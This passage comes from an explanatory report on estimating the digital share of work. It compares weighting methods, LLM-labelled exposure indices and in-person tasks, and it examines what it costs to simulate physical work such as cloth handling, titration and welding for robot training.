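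Covering much of the economy this way would also require recordings from many kinds of work. Video of people is far more plentiful than video of robots, and NVIDIA trained DreamDojo on 44,000 hours of human video, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. DreamDojo still needs further training for each robot. *WorldSample* (2026) likewise found that a general video model performed poorly on its target robot before such training. The published tests mostly involve tabletop tasks such as stacking cups, so they offer little evidence about welding or nursing.

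Some newer systems combine the two approaches. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes turning a real task into many simulated variations that developers can control. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues train a model to predict three-dimensional particles and touch signals, which a verifier could measure, as well as images. The model runs at more than 50 frames per second, but they warn that simulated cloth looks strange if the robot's arms move somewhere the training data didn't cover.

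## How the unit of counting and the weights change the share

Two researchers can agree on which tasks are digital and still publish very different shares, because they must also choose what to count and how to weight it. An invented economy of 100 workers shows how large the difference can be. Everyone works the same hours, and every occupation has ten tasks that each take a tenth of the working day.

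| Occupation | Workers | Wage | Digital tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 9 of 10 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 3 of 10 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 5 of 10 |

These labels give four different answers:

| What is counted | Calculation | Digital share |
|---|---|---|
| Listed tasks | (9 + 3 + 5) / 30 | 57% |
| Hours | (10 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.5) / 100 | 42% |
| Wages | (1,000 × 0.9 + 2,400 × 0.3 + 1,500 × 0.5) / 4,900 | 48% |
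| Jobs in which at least 60% of tasks are digital | 10 / 100 | 10% |

Counting listed tasks gives the highest share because A has as many tasks as B, although B employs six times as many people. Counting hours corrects for that. Weighting by wages brings the share partway back up, since A's workers earn the most. The share of jobs is lowest because it leaves out all the digital work in B and C, which is 33 of every 42 digital hours. The share of jobs also depends heavily on how many of a job's tasks must be digital for the job to count. If the threshold were half, C would count and the share would be 40%. If it were 30%, every job would count.

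Counting whole occupations can therefore give a much higher or lower share than counting tasks. For example, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assessed whole occupations and put 47% of American ones at high risk of automation, while Arntz and colleagues analysed tasks and arrived at 9%. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) cites this contrast to show how sensitive such estimates are to the unit of analysis.

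### Which gaps weighting can explain

The published figures are shares of tasks, jobs, wages or hours. Barnett's 34% is a share of listed tasks. Dingel and Neiman found that occupations people can do from home account for 37% of jobs and 46% of wages. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's 48.9% is a share of hours.

Weighting fully explains the nine points between Dingel and Neiman's two figures, because both use the same score for every occupation.

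Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, found a gap of about the same size using the exposure labels that GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues. Exposed tasks made up about 57% of labour input and 66% of the wage bill. If digital tasks follow the same pattern, weighting Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's ratings by wages would raise their 48.9% to the high fifties. A fairer comparison for the 48.9% is Dingel and Neiman's 37% of jobs, not their 46% of wages, since they assume that everyone works the same hours. The gap is then about 12 points rather than 3.

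Moving from tasks to hours seems to change the share much less. GPT-4 labelled about 55% of O*NET tasks as exposed, according to figures in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026). Weighting by labour input adds only about two points, although the weighted figure covers fewer tasks. The gap is also small in Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's ratings, where the share of tasks implied by their comparison with GPT-4 is 45%, four points below their share of hours.

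On that evidence, weighting by hours explains about 4 of the 15 percentage points between 34% and 48.9%. The other 11 must come from the definition of digital work or from the models that applied it, since the two studies differ in both. To separate these causes, someone would have to give the same models both definitions.

### How frequency ratings become hours

Bouquet and Sheffi describe how to turn O*NET's frequency ratings into shares of working time. Workers in the survey first say whether a task is part of their job. Those who say yes choose one of seven frequencies. Bouquet and Sheffi convert each frequency into a number of times per year. "Yearly or less" becomes 1, "daily" becomes 260 (once every working day), and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080.

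A task's share of an occupation's time is then

πₖ = Rₖfₖ / Σⱼ Rⱼfⱼ

Here Rₖ is the fraction of workers who do task k, and fₖ is the average number of times a year those workers do it. The sum covers all the occupation's tasks, so the shares add up to 1. Multiplying each share by the number of people in the occupation gives the task's share of national labour.

The formula doesn't include how long tasks take, so it treats every occurrence as equally long. Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day on design work at a computer and two minutes every hour checking a gauge on the factory floor. The formula counts the design work 260 times a year and the gauge checks 2,080 times, so it gives design work 260 / (260 + 2,080), or 11%, of the time spent on these two tasks. The actual share is 94%. The method therefore understates this engineer's digital work, but it probably overstates digital work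 for a nurse who enters readings between patients.

Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that the method may give too little weight to infrequent, lengthy "deep work", but they argue that frequency matters far more than duration. They think durations within a job are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one, while their frequency weights differ by up to 2,080 to one. The ten-to-one estimate seems too low, since the engineer's two tasks are ordinary and their durations differ by 120 to one.

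They also tested what would happen if non-routine tasks took longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new shares when non-routine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long. This test varies duration only between two broad classes of task, so it may miss large differences within each.

Many of these errors should cancel out in a national total, but they would not if digital tasks were systematically longer or shorter than physical ones. In the invented economy, doubling the length of every digital task would raise the digital share of hours from 42% to 57%, and halving it would lower the share to 29%. The same changes could raise Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's 48.9% to as much as 66% or lower it to as little as 32%. The actual change would be smaller, because occupations whose work is all digital or all physical would keep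 the same share.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's weights also use O*NET's importance ratings, but a task's importance is a doubtful guide to how much time workers spend on it. Responding to an engine failure, for example, is extremely important for a pilot but takes up almost none of the working year.

Bouquet and Sheffi used wages to compare the two kinds of weight. They expected people in more specialised occupations, where a few tasks take up most of the time, to earn more. With frequency-based shares, wages were about 6% higher for each standard deviation of specialisation. With importance ratings as weights, they were about 4% lower. Researchers therefore can't swap one kind of weight for the other and expect the same results. The test doesn't prove that the frequency-based shares are right, because it assumes that specialisation should raise wages.

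O*NET has frequency ratings for only about 12,500 of its roughly 18,800 tasks, which adds to the uncertainty. An estimate that covers the whole list, as Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's does, has to weight the remaining third some other way.

Counting hours also makes the result depend heavily on a small number of labels. In Bouquet and Sheffi's data, the top 1% of tasks, about 85 of them, account for 18% of all labour input, and the top 5% account for 45%. A wrong label on one of those 85 tasks changes the share about 18 times as much, on average, as it would in a simple count of tasks. But errors are also easier to find, because people could check the 425 or so tasks in the top 5% by hand.

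A more direct approach is to ask workers how they spend their time. Shao and colleagues did this in their survey about AI agents, but workers could only answer 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the working day, which is too coarse for a task that takes ten minutes. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important activities in their occupation and asked which they regularly did. The answers show whether people do an activity, but not for how long. Bouquet and Sheffi suggest using time-use surveys to estimate durations.

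### How filters change the count

Some studies select computer tasks for purposes other than measuring the digital share, but their counts can be mistaken for estimates of it. Shao and colleagues kept 2,131 of O*NET's 18,796 tasks, or 11%. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted the same filters to study which tasks workers find meaningful, and kept 10,131, or 54%.

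Both studies included only tasks that O*NET had labelled as core or supplemental. Both also used GPT-4o to judge whether the occupation mainly involves using computers and whether a worker could do the task on one. The occupation test removes a lot of digital work. For example, a nurse's record-keeping is excluded if GPT-4o classifies nursing as not mainly involving computers.

Ranjit and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o had rejected occupations in nursing and education that other researchers consider exposed to AI, so they exempted 427 occupations from the filters by hand.

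This exemption probably explains most of the difference. Ranjit and colleagues' list has about 20 tasks per occupation, almost the same as O*NET as a whole, while Shao and colleagues' list has about seven. The exempt occupations therefore seem to have kept nearly all their tasks, including ones that nobody could do on a computer.

The studies may also differ in how often people must do a task for it to count. Shao and colleagues kept only tasks that people do more often than monthly. Ranjit and colleagues mention a limit to daily or weekly tasks in a diagram caption, but not in their description of the filters.

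Suppose GPT-4o decided that only occupation A in the invented economy mainly involved computers. Shao and colleagues' questions would then keep only A's nine digital tasks, or 30% of the list. Exempting C from both questions would add all ten of its tasks and raise the share to 63%. The true share of digital tasks is 57% in both cases.

OpenAI applied a threshold to whole occupations when it built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests AI models on realistic professional work. OpenAI classed an occupation as predominantly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital. In each of the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, it chose the highest-compensation occupations that met this threshold. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

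The $3 trillion differs from the wages paid for digital work because it includes pay for physical tasks in those 44 occupations and leaves out digital work everywhere else. In the invented economy, only A would pass the 60% threshold. Its workers earn 20% of all wages, while digital tasks across the economy account for 48%. The rule makes sense for choosing where to test a model, since it favours well-paid work that a model can attempt on a computer.

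### How stable the indices are

Mouchel and colleagues tested how much the choices behind an exposure index affect its results. They had seven language models rate every O*NET task on an updated version of Eloundou and colleagues' scale, with half credit for tasks that would need additional software, access to internal data or the ability to interpret images. They then averaged the scores within each occupation, weighted by Bouquet and Sheffi's time shares, and counted the workers in occupations that scored above 0.5.

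They then varied two things. In some versions, the models received extra context, consisting of news and research about AI, facts about the workplace, and instructions to identify the part of the task that takes most of the time. In some versions, the researchers also calibrated the scores to how people actually use Anthropic's Claude. The share of American workers in exposed occupations ranged from 23% to 53%:

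| | Not calibrated | Calibrated to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | 52.8% | 38.2% |
| With context | 29.9% | 23.0% |

The threshold exaggerates the differences between versions. From the highest version to the lowest, the average task score fell by 45%, while the number of workers in exposed occupations fell by 56%.

The credit given to tasks that depend on software that doesn't exist yet mattered even more. With the same older GPT-4 labels, the number of workers in exposed occupations rises from 5.5 million (about 4% of the workforce) when those tasks get no credit to 74.1 million (about 57%) when they get full credit. Mouchel and colleagues argue that evidence about AI can't settle how much credit to give, because that depends on the purpose of the index.

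Rankings were steadier, and the calibrated index with context put occupations in nearly the same order as GPT-4's labels, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the correlation fell to 0.54 when tasks that need further software or image understanding got no credit. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also cite Gimbel and colleagues' comparison of seven exposure measures, which found that the measures agreed least about the most exposed occupations. An index may therefore separate office work from construction well but be unreliable about which office jobs are most exposed.

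The digital share should be more stable than exposure, and Mouchel and colleagues' results somewhat support this. All four versions of their index scored a non-physical task higher than one Tomlinson and colleagues had classified as physical about 87% to 92% of the time. However, the extra context lowered the average task score from 0.47 to 0.31 before calibration. If digital ratings are anywhere near as sensitive to the context the models are given, differences in instructions could account for much of the gap between Barnett's figure and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's.

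Changing the list of tasks can change the exposed share as much as changing the labels. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) transferred exposure labels from O*NET tasks to the steps in a catalogue of business processes by matching each step to the most similar task. The exposed share fell from 44% to 12%, but much of that fall may be artificial because the paper counted every step without a match as unexposed.

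### Outside the United States

American estimates don't transfer easily to other countries, because countries have different mixes of occupations and people in the same occupation may work differently. Suppose another country has the same three occupations as the invented economy, but with 5 workers in A, 85 in B and 10 in C. Its digital share of hours is 35% rather than 42%. If workers in B also keep paper records, and so do only one of their ten tasks digitally instead of three, the share falls to 18%.

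A study that combines American task labels with another country's employment data captures only the first change. That is probably why Dingel and Neiman's estimate for Ghana was so much higher than the one from a survey of local workers. Work that is common in poorer countries, such as subsistence farming, may not fit any American occupation well.

In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) tried to capture the second change too. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, label the same 18,797 O*NET tasks separately for each of 124 countries. A task counts as exposed if existing technology could take over a meaningful part of it at an acceptable cost and quality. The exposed share ranges from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

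These shares include work that robots could do and depend heavily on cost, so they don't measure how much work is digital. A payroll task could be done on a computer anywhere, but automating it may not be worthwhile where wages are low or electricity is unreliable. The share of work that people could do on a computer should therefore vary less between countries than the share they already do that way or the share they could profitably automate.

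The country labels also depend on what one model has learned about each country. Garg and colleagues checked them against existing indices, firms' reports of using AI and answers from another family of models, but those checks can't show how a clerk in South Sudan keeps accounts. Mouchel and colleagues, whose index also relies on O*NET, say that nobody has established whether it applies to other labour markets.

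Local surveys avoid some of these problems. Eurofound (2025), the EU agency for research on working conditions, describes a module of the EU labour force survey in which workers report their tasks and use of digital devices. In *Digital score for occupations*, Mushkudiani, Vuik and colleagues (2026) describe Statistics Netherlands' own measure, which scores each occupation by the complexity of the digital skills it requires. The Dutch score measures skills instead of time, so a radiographer could score highly while spending much of the day positioning patients.

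## Whether mixed and in-person tasks count as digital

A radiographer positions patients and looks at images on a screen, and many individual O*NET tasks also combine physical and on-screen work. Other tasks, such as leading a class or persuading a customer, involve no physical handling, but people usually do them face to face. Researchers who agree that bookkeeping is digital and cooking is not can still disagree about whether mixed and in-person tasks count as digital.

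### Splitting a task into activities

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rate the two parts of "Diagnose and repair heating systems" separately. The diagnosis is purely digital (C2 and D0), while the repair follows a procedure in unpredictable surroundings (C1 and D3). If each part takes half the time, half of the task's hours count as digital, but all of them would count as physical if the task were rated as a whole.

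Splitting mixed tasks should also make the ratings more consistent. When a task gets a single rating, each model has to guess how much weight to give each part, and their guesses differ.

The example they work through in detail turns out differently. Chiropractors diagnose health problems by reviewing patients' histories, questioning and examining them, and interpreting X-rays. O*NET links this task to three activities:

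| Activity | Cognitive level | Physical level |
|---|---|---|
| Gather medical information from patient histories | C2 | D1 |
| Examine patients to assess general physical condition | C3 | D3 |
| Diagnose medical conditions | C3 | D3 |

None of these activities is purely digital, so splitting the task does not increase the digital share. It only separates taking a history, which requires no physical handling, from the rest.

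The method also doesn't split most O*NET tasks. It matched 18,796 tasks with activities to produce 23,850 task-activity pairs. Every task has at least one activity, so at most 5,054 tasks, or 27%, can have more than one. The rest have a single label, even if their wording describes both thinking and handling objects.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga don't report what the digital share would be if they hadn't split tasks into activities. The difference is probably modest, because splitting matters only for tasks with both digital and physical activities, and it can lower the share as well as raise it. They also don't explain how they divide a task's time among its activities, which requires an assumption because O*NET rates frequency and importance only for whole tasks.

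### Whether the parts come apart

One objection to counting diagnosis as digital work is that it often needs someone on site. A heating technician takes off a panel, measures the gas pressure, listens to the pump and chooses the next test based on the last result. Sometimes the technician replaces a part to see whether the fault goes away, so the repair is also a test. The reasoning could be done on a computer elsewhere, but only if someone at the boiler supplies the readings.

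Some of the ratings reflect this. The chiropractor's diagnosis is rated D3, although the reasoning after the examination involves no physical work. The plumber's task of filling pipes with water or air and watching pressure gauges to locate leaks is also D3. The ratings are inconsistent, because the heating diagnosis also depends on an inspection but is rated D0. Still, the D3 ratings mean that the 48.9% figure for digital labour time already leaves out some diagnostic reasoning that depends on physical work, so the objection weakens the figure less than the heating example suggests.

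Even when two parts of a task could be separated, a business may not find it worthwhile. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models how a firm groups a sequence of tasks into jobs. Using separate specialists saves money because the firm doesn't pay for a skill while the worker is doing something that doesn't need it, but passing work between people takes time. In one three-task example, three separate jobs are cheapest if handing over takes no time. Once it does, giving the first two tasks to one worker is cheapest. With a boiler, handing over means describing the symptoms to someone elsewhere and waiting for an answer. If that takes longer than the diagnosis itself, the technician will probably keep doing both parts.

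AI could encourage either splitting jobs or combining tasks. If it takes over a task and leaves a worker only to check the result, the worker needs less skill and costs less while waiting, which favours splitting the job. If it makes the remaining tasks shorter, combining them becomes cheaper.

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of these measures, warns that scores which treat tasks as independent will misjudge which jobs are at risk, because the risk also depends on which tasks are adjacent. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), AI can remove a task from a job whose tasks are loosely connected, leaving the worker with a narrower job, but closer connections can keep the tasks together. It also notes that there is little direct evidence from real projects, so we don't know how many mixed tasks would be split up in practice.

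An agent can practise diagnosis in a training environment even if nobody would pay for diagnosis as a separate service. For example, a builder could write a simulated boiler with a hidden fault, have it return temperature or pressure readings on request, and check whether the agent names the fault. The person who takes the readings on site and describes the problem to the agent would be harder to simulate, because real people misread dials and describe noises badly.

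### Rules that keep the task whole

Other studies give each mixed task one label, so they need a rule for choosing it. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses a majority rule. Language models break a task into a few subtasks, rate each one, and combine the ratings into an exposure label. A task counts as unexposed if more than half of it is physical or depends on in-person interaction that text and browser actions can't replace. It also counts as unexposed if the main obstacle is live interaction, such as giving a speech or instructing people.

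A majority rule can move a whole task across the line when its composition changes slightly. Suppose a technician spends ten hours on the heating task and the diagnosis really can happen on a computer. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | Digital hours if diagnosis takes 4 hours | Digital hours if diagnosis takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Any physical work makes the whole task physical | 0 | 0 |
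| The larger part decides for the whole task | 0 | 10 |
| Each of the two activities counts for half the time | 5 | 5 |
| Each activity counts for its actual time | 4 | 6 |

If the diagnosis has to happen on site, every entry should be zero.

Barnett applies the strictest rule, labeling a task remote-capable only if a person could do all of it from home. This probably explains part of the gap between his 34% of tasks and the 45% implied by Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's ratings. It can't easily explain the whole gap, since at most 27% of tasks combine several activities.

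Mouchel and colleagues measure exposure, not how much work is digital. Their models label more tasks unexposed than GPT-4 did under Eloundou and colleagues' original rules. Mouchel and colleagues attribute this to the extra context their models received, including O*NET data on things such as face-to-face discussion.

The scores for wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives fell especially far. Eloundou and colleagues' labels give these jobs an exposure of 62%, while the three newer models give 30% to 37%. A measure based on how people use Anthropic's Claude gives 63%. The newer rule may therefore give too little weight to the computer work that surrounds a sales meeting, although the models may also have scored these jobs lower because the work relies on companies' internal systems.

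In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) set out to test language models on work from as many occupations as possible, including mostly physical ones. GPT-4 first selected 11,768 of 18,786 O*NET tasks (62.6%) on which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then turned each task into short written assignments.

GPT-5 also estimated how much of the original task each assignment represented, choosing one of six ranges from 0–10% to 90–100%. It was instructed to discount physical, sensory and interpersonal work. In one of the examples it received, writing a procedure for helping someone eat represents 0–10% of a home health aide's task of helping clients bathe, eat and dress. Drafting a user manual represents 90–100% of a technical writer's task.

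Multiplying these estimates by working hours could give a digital share that counts mixed tasks as partly digital. But Mertens and colleagues use the estimates to filter out unrepresentative assignments. The estimates depend on the assignment as well as the task, so a badly chosen assignment would make a task look less digital than it is. The estimates also cover only written output, so a job done entirely by video call could score low.

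The 62.6% doesn't measure how much work is digital either, because a task with only a small written part can pass. This also affects what the test results mean. Experienced workers judged 69% of the models' answers in installation, maintenance and repair to be usable without edits, the highest rate of any occupational group, compared with 50% in law, the lowest. The models were evidently good at the paperwork and advice in repair jobs, but the test included no actual repairs.

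*The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) classifies each task as mental or physical, and separately as individual or collaborative, so handling and human contact don't share one label. Leading a class would be mental and collaborative, and filleting a fish would be physical and individual. The distinction is useful, but a collaborative task need not happen in person. For example, two programmers can fix a fault together over a video call.

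### Tasks that need presence but no handling

Lessons, sales pitches and staff meetings consist mostly of speech, pictures and gestures, which a video call can carry. Many such tasks moved to video during the pandemic. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga accept this reasoning when they rate a whiteboard mathematics lesson as purely digital.

The reasoning works less well for care and supervision. Helping a patient wash is physical by any definition. Sitting with a lonely patient involves no handling, but it would be a different service over the phone. Some supervision can be done from anywhere, such as an office manager's review of a report, but a foreman has to see the building site. The mathematics teacher also watches the pupils' faces and walks between the desks, so the lesson is purely digital only if cameras can replace the teacher's presence in the room.

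McKinsey Global Institute's *What's next for remote work*, an analysis from late 2020, gives two figures for the share of working time that could be remote. The first includes every activity that people could do remotely. The second leaves out activities that clearly go better in person, such as teaching, counselling, negotiating, giving feedback and introducing new employees. For the United Kingdom, the first figure is almost half and the second is a third.

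These British figures are about as far apart as Barnett's 34% and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's 48.9%. How in-person work is counted could therefore explain most of the American gap, though the similarity may be a coincidence, since the countries and methods differ.

The evidence for the narrower figure is fairly weak. McKinsey Global Institute reports that parents and teachers thought quality had suffered when lessons moved online, but it doesn't report what pupils learned. It expects general practitioners, who can talk to patients through a screen, to do much more remotely than surgeons or X-ray technicians, and estimates that health professionals overall could work remotely for 11% of their time. That estimate is a judgement about which tasks suit a video call and doesn't include a comparison of patients' health after video and in-person care.

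Schools and clinics tried video on a large scale, then mostly went back to meeting people in person. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, education workers and healthcare practitioners each did only 7.6% of their work hours at home, and some of those hours must have gone on marking and records. The return to in-person work suggests that video was an imperfect substitute, but it doesn't prove that the teaching itself was worse, because schools also look after children while their parents work.

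In 2023, Frey and Osborne, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, argued that presence has a value of its own. They expect AI to make it more valuable, because persuasive writing will no longer distinguish one person from another. They also give several examples of work that depends on trust:

- Some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and Frey and Osborne think that personal relationships help.
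- When venture capital moved online during the pandemic, investors relied more on their existing networks and on partners they had worked with before.
- Amazon gives its largest suppliers a human account manager but uses AI to negotiate smaller contracts.

The venture capital example is the most relevant, because it shows people changing their behaviour when they could no longer meet. The comparison of doctors shows that persuasion matters, but not that it has to happen in person. The Amazon example shows that customers prefer human account managers to AI, but they don't necessarily need to meet them, and the managers may do much of their work by phone.

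Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found a similar confusion in the physical-presence scale that they tried and dropped. It gave a janitor and a priest celebrating the Eucharist the same score, which made them look equally protected from automation. But a cleaning robot could do some of the janitor's work, while no machine could replace the priest without changing what the rite is.

Counting in-person presence under the physical and regulatory scales suits a study of automation, but makes it harder to tell how much work is digital. Work that customers merely expect a person to do is rated R1, the second-lowest regulatory level. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect such preferences to give way within about one to three years where AI is much cheaper, as in tutoring, so they keep R1 work in both the 48.9% and their narrower figure of 40.2%. They report R0 and R1 only as a combined 80.4% of labour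 time, so readers cannot subtract R1 work from the published totals. Subtracting it would be a rough correction anyway, because R1 covers preferences for a certain kind of professional as well as for meeting in person.

### When the work is reorganised

Some physical work becomes digital because people change how they do it. In Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's plumbing example, photographs and an AI model replaced a plumber's visit. They argue that plumbers earn their money largely by knowing which wrench to turn, and where and why. If an AI model supplies that knowledge, an untrained person can do some of the physical work. Plumbers keep the jobs that are physically difficult, need deeper knowledge or legally require a licence.

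A change like this affects the statistics in odd ways. If a householder does the repair, the physical work is unpaid and drops out of the employment data, so the digital share of paid work rises slightly although nobody's paid task has become digital. If a company instead sends a trainee with a camera, the physical hours stay in the data and the diagnosis moves to a computer. If AI takes over digital tasks entirely, the digital share of human labour falls.

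Sensors can replace tasks that consist of looking or moving around. A guard doesn't have to check every window if sensors show which ones are open, and acoustic devices can help plumbers find leaks. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's narrower figure would rise from 40.2% to 50.5% if it included the part of this work (D1) that AI could help with and that no professional or legal rule restricts. In March 2026 they expected this to become technically possible within about two years, using devices such as smartphones and wearables.

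Adoption could take much longer. A 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23% of the exposed computer-vision tasks it examined would be worth automating at current costs. A camera may never pay for itself if it replaces only ten minutes of visual checks a day.

Frey and Osborne argue more generally that automation often removes a task instead of copying it. The lamplighter's job disappeared even though nobody built a robot to climb lampposts. A researcher who asked whether a machine could do each of the lamplighter's tasks would have concluded that the job was safe. The same method would have given the wrong answer for lift operators and switchboard operators.

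Sometimes the change requires only a different division of labour. McKinsey Global Institute estimates that a floral designer could do between a quarter and a half of the job remotely, by taking orders and arranging deliveries. To make more of the work remote, the shop would have to divide the designer's tasks among its staff, so that one person handled the flowers and another worked at a computer. The shop would still do the same work, but one of its jobs would be fully digital.

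O*NET's task statements record existing jobs, so they describe none of these alternatives. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga accordingly limit their results to the economy as currently organised, with its existing occupations, firms and tasks. Their 48.9% figure doesn't measure how much work would be digital if firms redesigned it around cameras and AI.

Developers of training environments don't have to accept the same limit. To automate a night patrol, for example, they could simulate a robot walking through a building, with stairs, doors and poor lighting. Or they could simulate the readings from sensors on the doors and windows, which would need hardly any physics.

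## What simulating physical work costs compared with simulating software

An agent can practise on a real spreadsheet program, but the equations for a simulated towel only approximate how a real towel behaves. Much of the extra cost of simulating physical work comes from making the approximation accurate enough and testing its accuracy.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the difference between a simulated world and the real one the reality gap. What matters for training is the sim-to-real gap, the performance a policy π loses when it moves from the simulator to a real robot. They measure it as

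gap(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the average reward that the policy earns in each world. The gap can be small even in an inaccurate simulator, provided the policy copes with the inaccuracies. It can also be large in a fairly accurate one, if the policy has learned to exploit an error in the physics.

A simulation of physical work can't be perfectly accurate and doesn't need to be, so its builder has to decide how much realism each task needs. For example, Aggarwal and Welleck don't expect their simulated titration to cover every chemical reaction, but the liquid has to form drops, mix, and turn pink rather than red at the endpoint.

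Some software environments, such as imitations of closed websites, are also approximations. But another programmer could in principle copy a website's rules exactly, while nobody has exact rules for how a towel moves.

### Writing the physics

Contact between objects is a major source of error in physical simulations. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and two surfaces can stick, slip and separate within a moment. To save computing time, most simulators use simpler models, such as ones that treat contact as occurring at single points. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a robot control policy trained on these models may drop real objects.

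Simulating a single interaction with cloth can take a lot of work. In *FabricBench*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the movements a two-armed robot uses to pick up a T-shirt, hold it and let it go. These movements work reliably on the real robot. The researchers replayed them 45 times in each of four simulator set-ups. With the standard cloth in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, the simulated robot grasped the shirt three times and never held it. In two other set-ups, it usually held the shirt but never let go. Only the researchers' own contact model completed all three stages, and it did so in every replay.

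In those two set-ups, the robot failed to let go because its fingers stayed inside the fabric. A simulator represents cloth as a mesh of small triangles, and if it checks for contact only at their corners, a finger can slip between them. Hu and colleagues' model checks the whole triangle. The robot released the T-shirt in all 20 attempts with that check and in 7 of 20 without it.

A shortcut in how existing simulators calculate friction can also keep cloth on the finger. With this shortcut, a piece of cloth under any load creeps slowly through the gripper at a speed

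v = ε(1 − √(1 − ρ))

where ε is a constant in the friction model and ρ is the load as a fraction of the most that friction can hold. To stop the cloth sliding out, the builder sets the friction coefficient μ higher than it really is. But the grip of cloth wrapped around a finger through an angle θ grows with e^(μθ). For cloth wrapped halfway round, tripling μ from 0.5 to 1.5 raises that factor from about 5 to about 111, so the cloth stays on the finger when the gripper opens.

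Hu and colleagues' model avoids the creep by recording where the cloth first stuck and letting it slide only when the force exceeds the real friction limit. Together, their changes increased the time for each simulation step from 3.7 milliseconds in the original solver to 4.8, which is still faster than Isaac Sim. The changes mainly required expertise rather than computing. Other accurate methods for cloth are about ten times slower than the usual ones.

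Some earlier simulators avoid the problem by attaching the cloth to the gripper whenever the gripper closes near it. This takes little compute but distorts the results. When Hu and colleagues tried it with one policy, successful lifts of a piece of silk fell from 19 out of 50 to 9, because small fluctuations in the gripper's commands made the gripper drop the cloth.

Simulating liquids requires less delicate modelling of contact but a lot of computation. Aggarwal and Welleck simulate a titration with 348,160 particles and track the mixture of chemicals in each one, so that the colour appears where the drop lands.

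### Measurements, scenes and computing time

A physics simulation needs correct values for mass, friction and stiffness as well as correct equations. Some of these values are hard to measure, and others change as a battery drains, a motor warms up or a joint wears out.

A single wrong value, such as an object's weight, can make a simulated robot test misleading. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tests of robots moving objects, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 put a single object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The paper attributes the gap largely to the bin, which was much lighter in reality than in the simulation and easier to knock out of place.

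Building a simulated scene used to take a lot of skilled labour but has become cheap. *Zero-HLM* (2026) reports that reconstructing a real scene and seven objects for a humanoid robot took 7 hours 13 minutes and cost $22.82. *SceneCode* (2026) reports averages of 7 hours 25 minutes and $21.73 for inventing an indoor scene. These costs cover computing, not the researchers' time.

A cheap scene may not be accurate enough for fine work. Zero-HLM's reconstruction differed from a laser scan by about 5.5 cm, an error that may be acceptable for walking up to a table but would be far too large for plugging in a cable. AI-generated shapes can also look right but be unusable. Hu and colleagues found that AI-generated garments usually had two layers instead of one and consisted of hundreds of disconnected pieces. The researchers instead made 10,000 usable objects by varying high-quality templates.

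Detailed physics simulations also run slowly. Aggarwal and Welleck accept simulations up to 200 times slower than real time. At that limit, one minute of work takes 3 hours 20 minutes to simulate, and 128 attempts take about 427 machine-hours. Many simulations run much faster than this, and a developer can run attempts in parallel, but the machine time still costs money. Desktop programs need little computing power by comparison, and Aggarwal and colleagues needed only about four processors for each software environment.

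Finally, somebody has to test the result on a real robot. For *RoboBuilder* (2026), in which AI agents design robots, researchers built and tested 135 robots by hand. This took roughly 240 hours of labour, or less than two hours per robot, plus 106 hours of 3D printing. But these robots were simple, and testing one that welds or lifts patients would cost far more.

### Closing the sim-to-real gap

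The most common remedy is to vary the physics at random. If a robot practises with many values for friction, mass and lighting, the real values are more likely to fall within the range it has practised on. Aggarwal and Welleck's welding simulation has 10,000 variations, which shift the steel plate, change how far the wire sticks out of the torch, and add a draught that can blow away the shielding gas.

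Randomisation works only for differences the builder thought to include. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), researchers trained a humanoid to walk and then tested it on a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. It fell after every training run that used ordinary randomisation, but crossed the mat after every run in which they instead disturbed the forces at its joints. The disturbances presumably stood in for many kinds of error that nobody had modelled separately.

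Another remedy is to record how the real robot moves and adjust the simulator's parameters until the simulated robot moves the same way. This can't help if the simulator's equations are wrong. For example, no friction value will make an arm bend if the equations treat it as rigid. Researchers can then train a second model to predict and correct the simulator's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues cite uses of this method for fast drones and soft robotic arms.

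Developers can also mix real recordings into the simulated training data, or choose inputs that differ less between simulation and reality. Distance measurements usually transfer better than colour images because realistic lighting and textures are hard to render.

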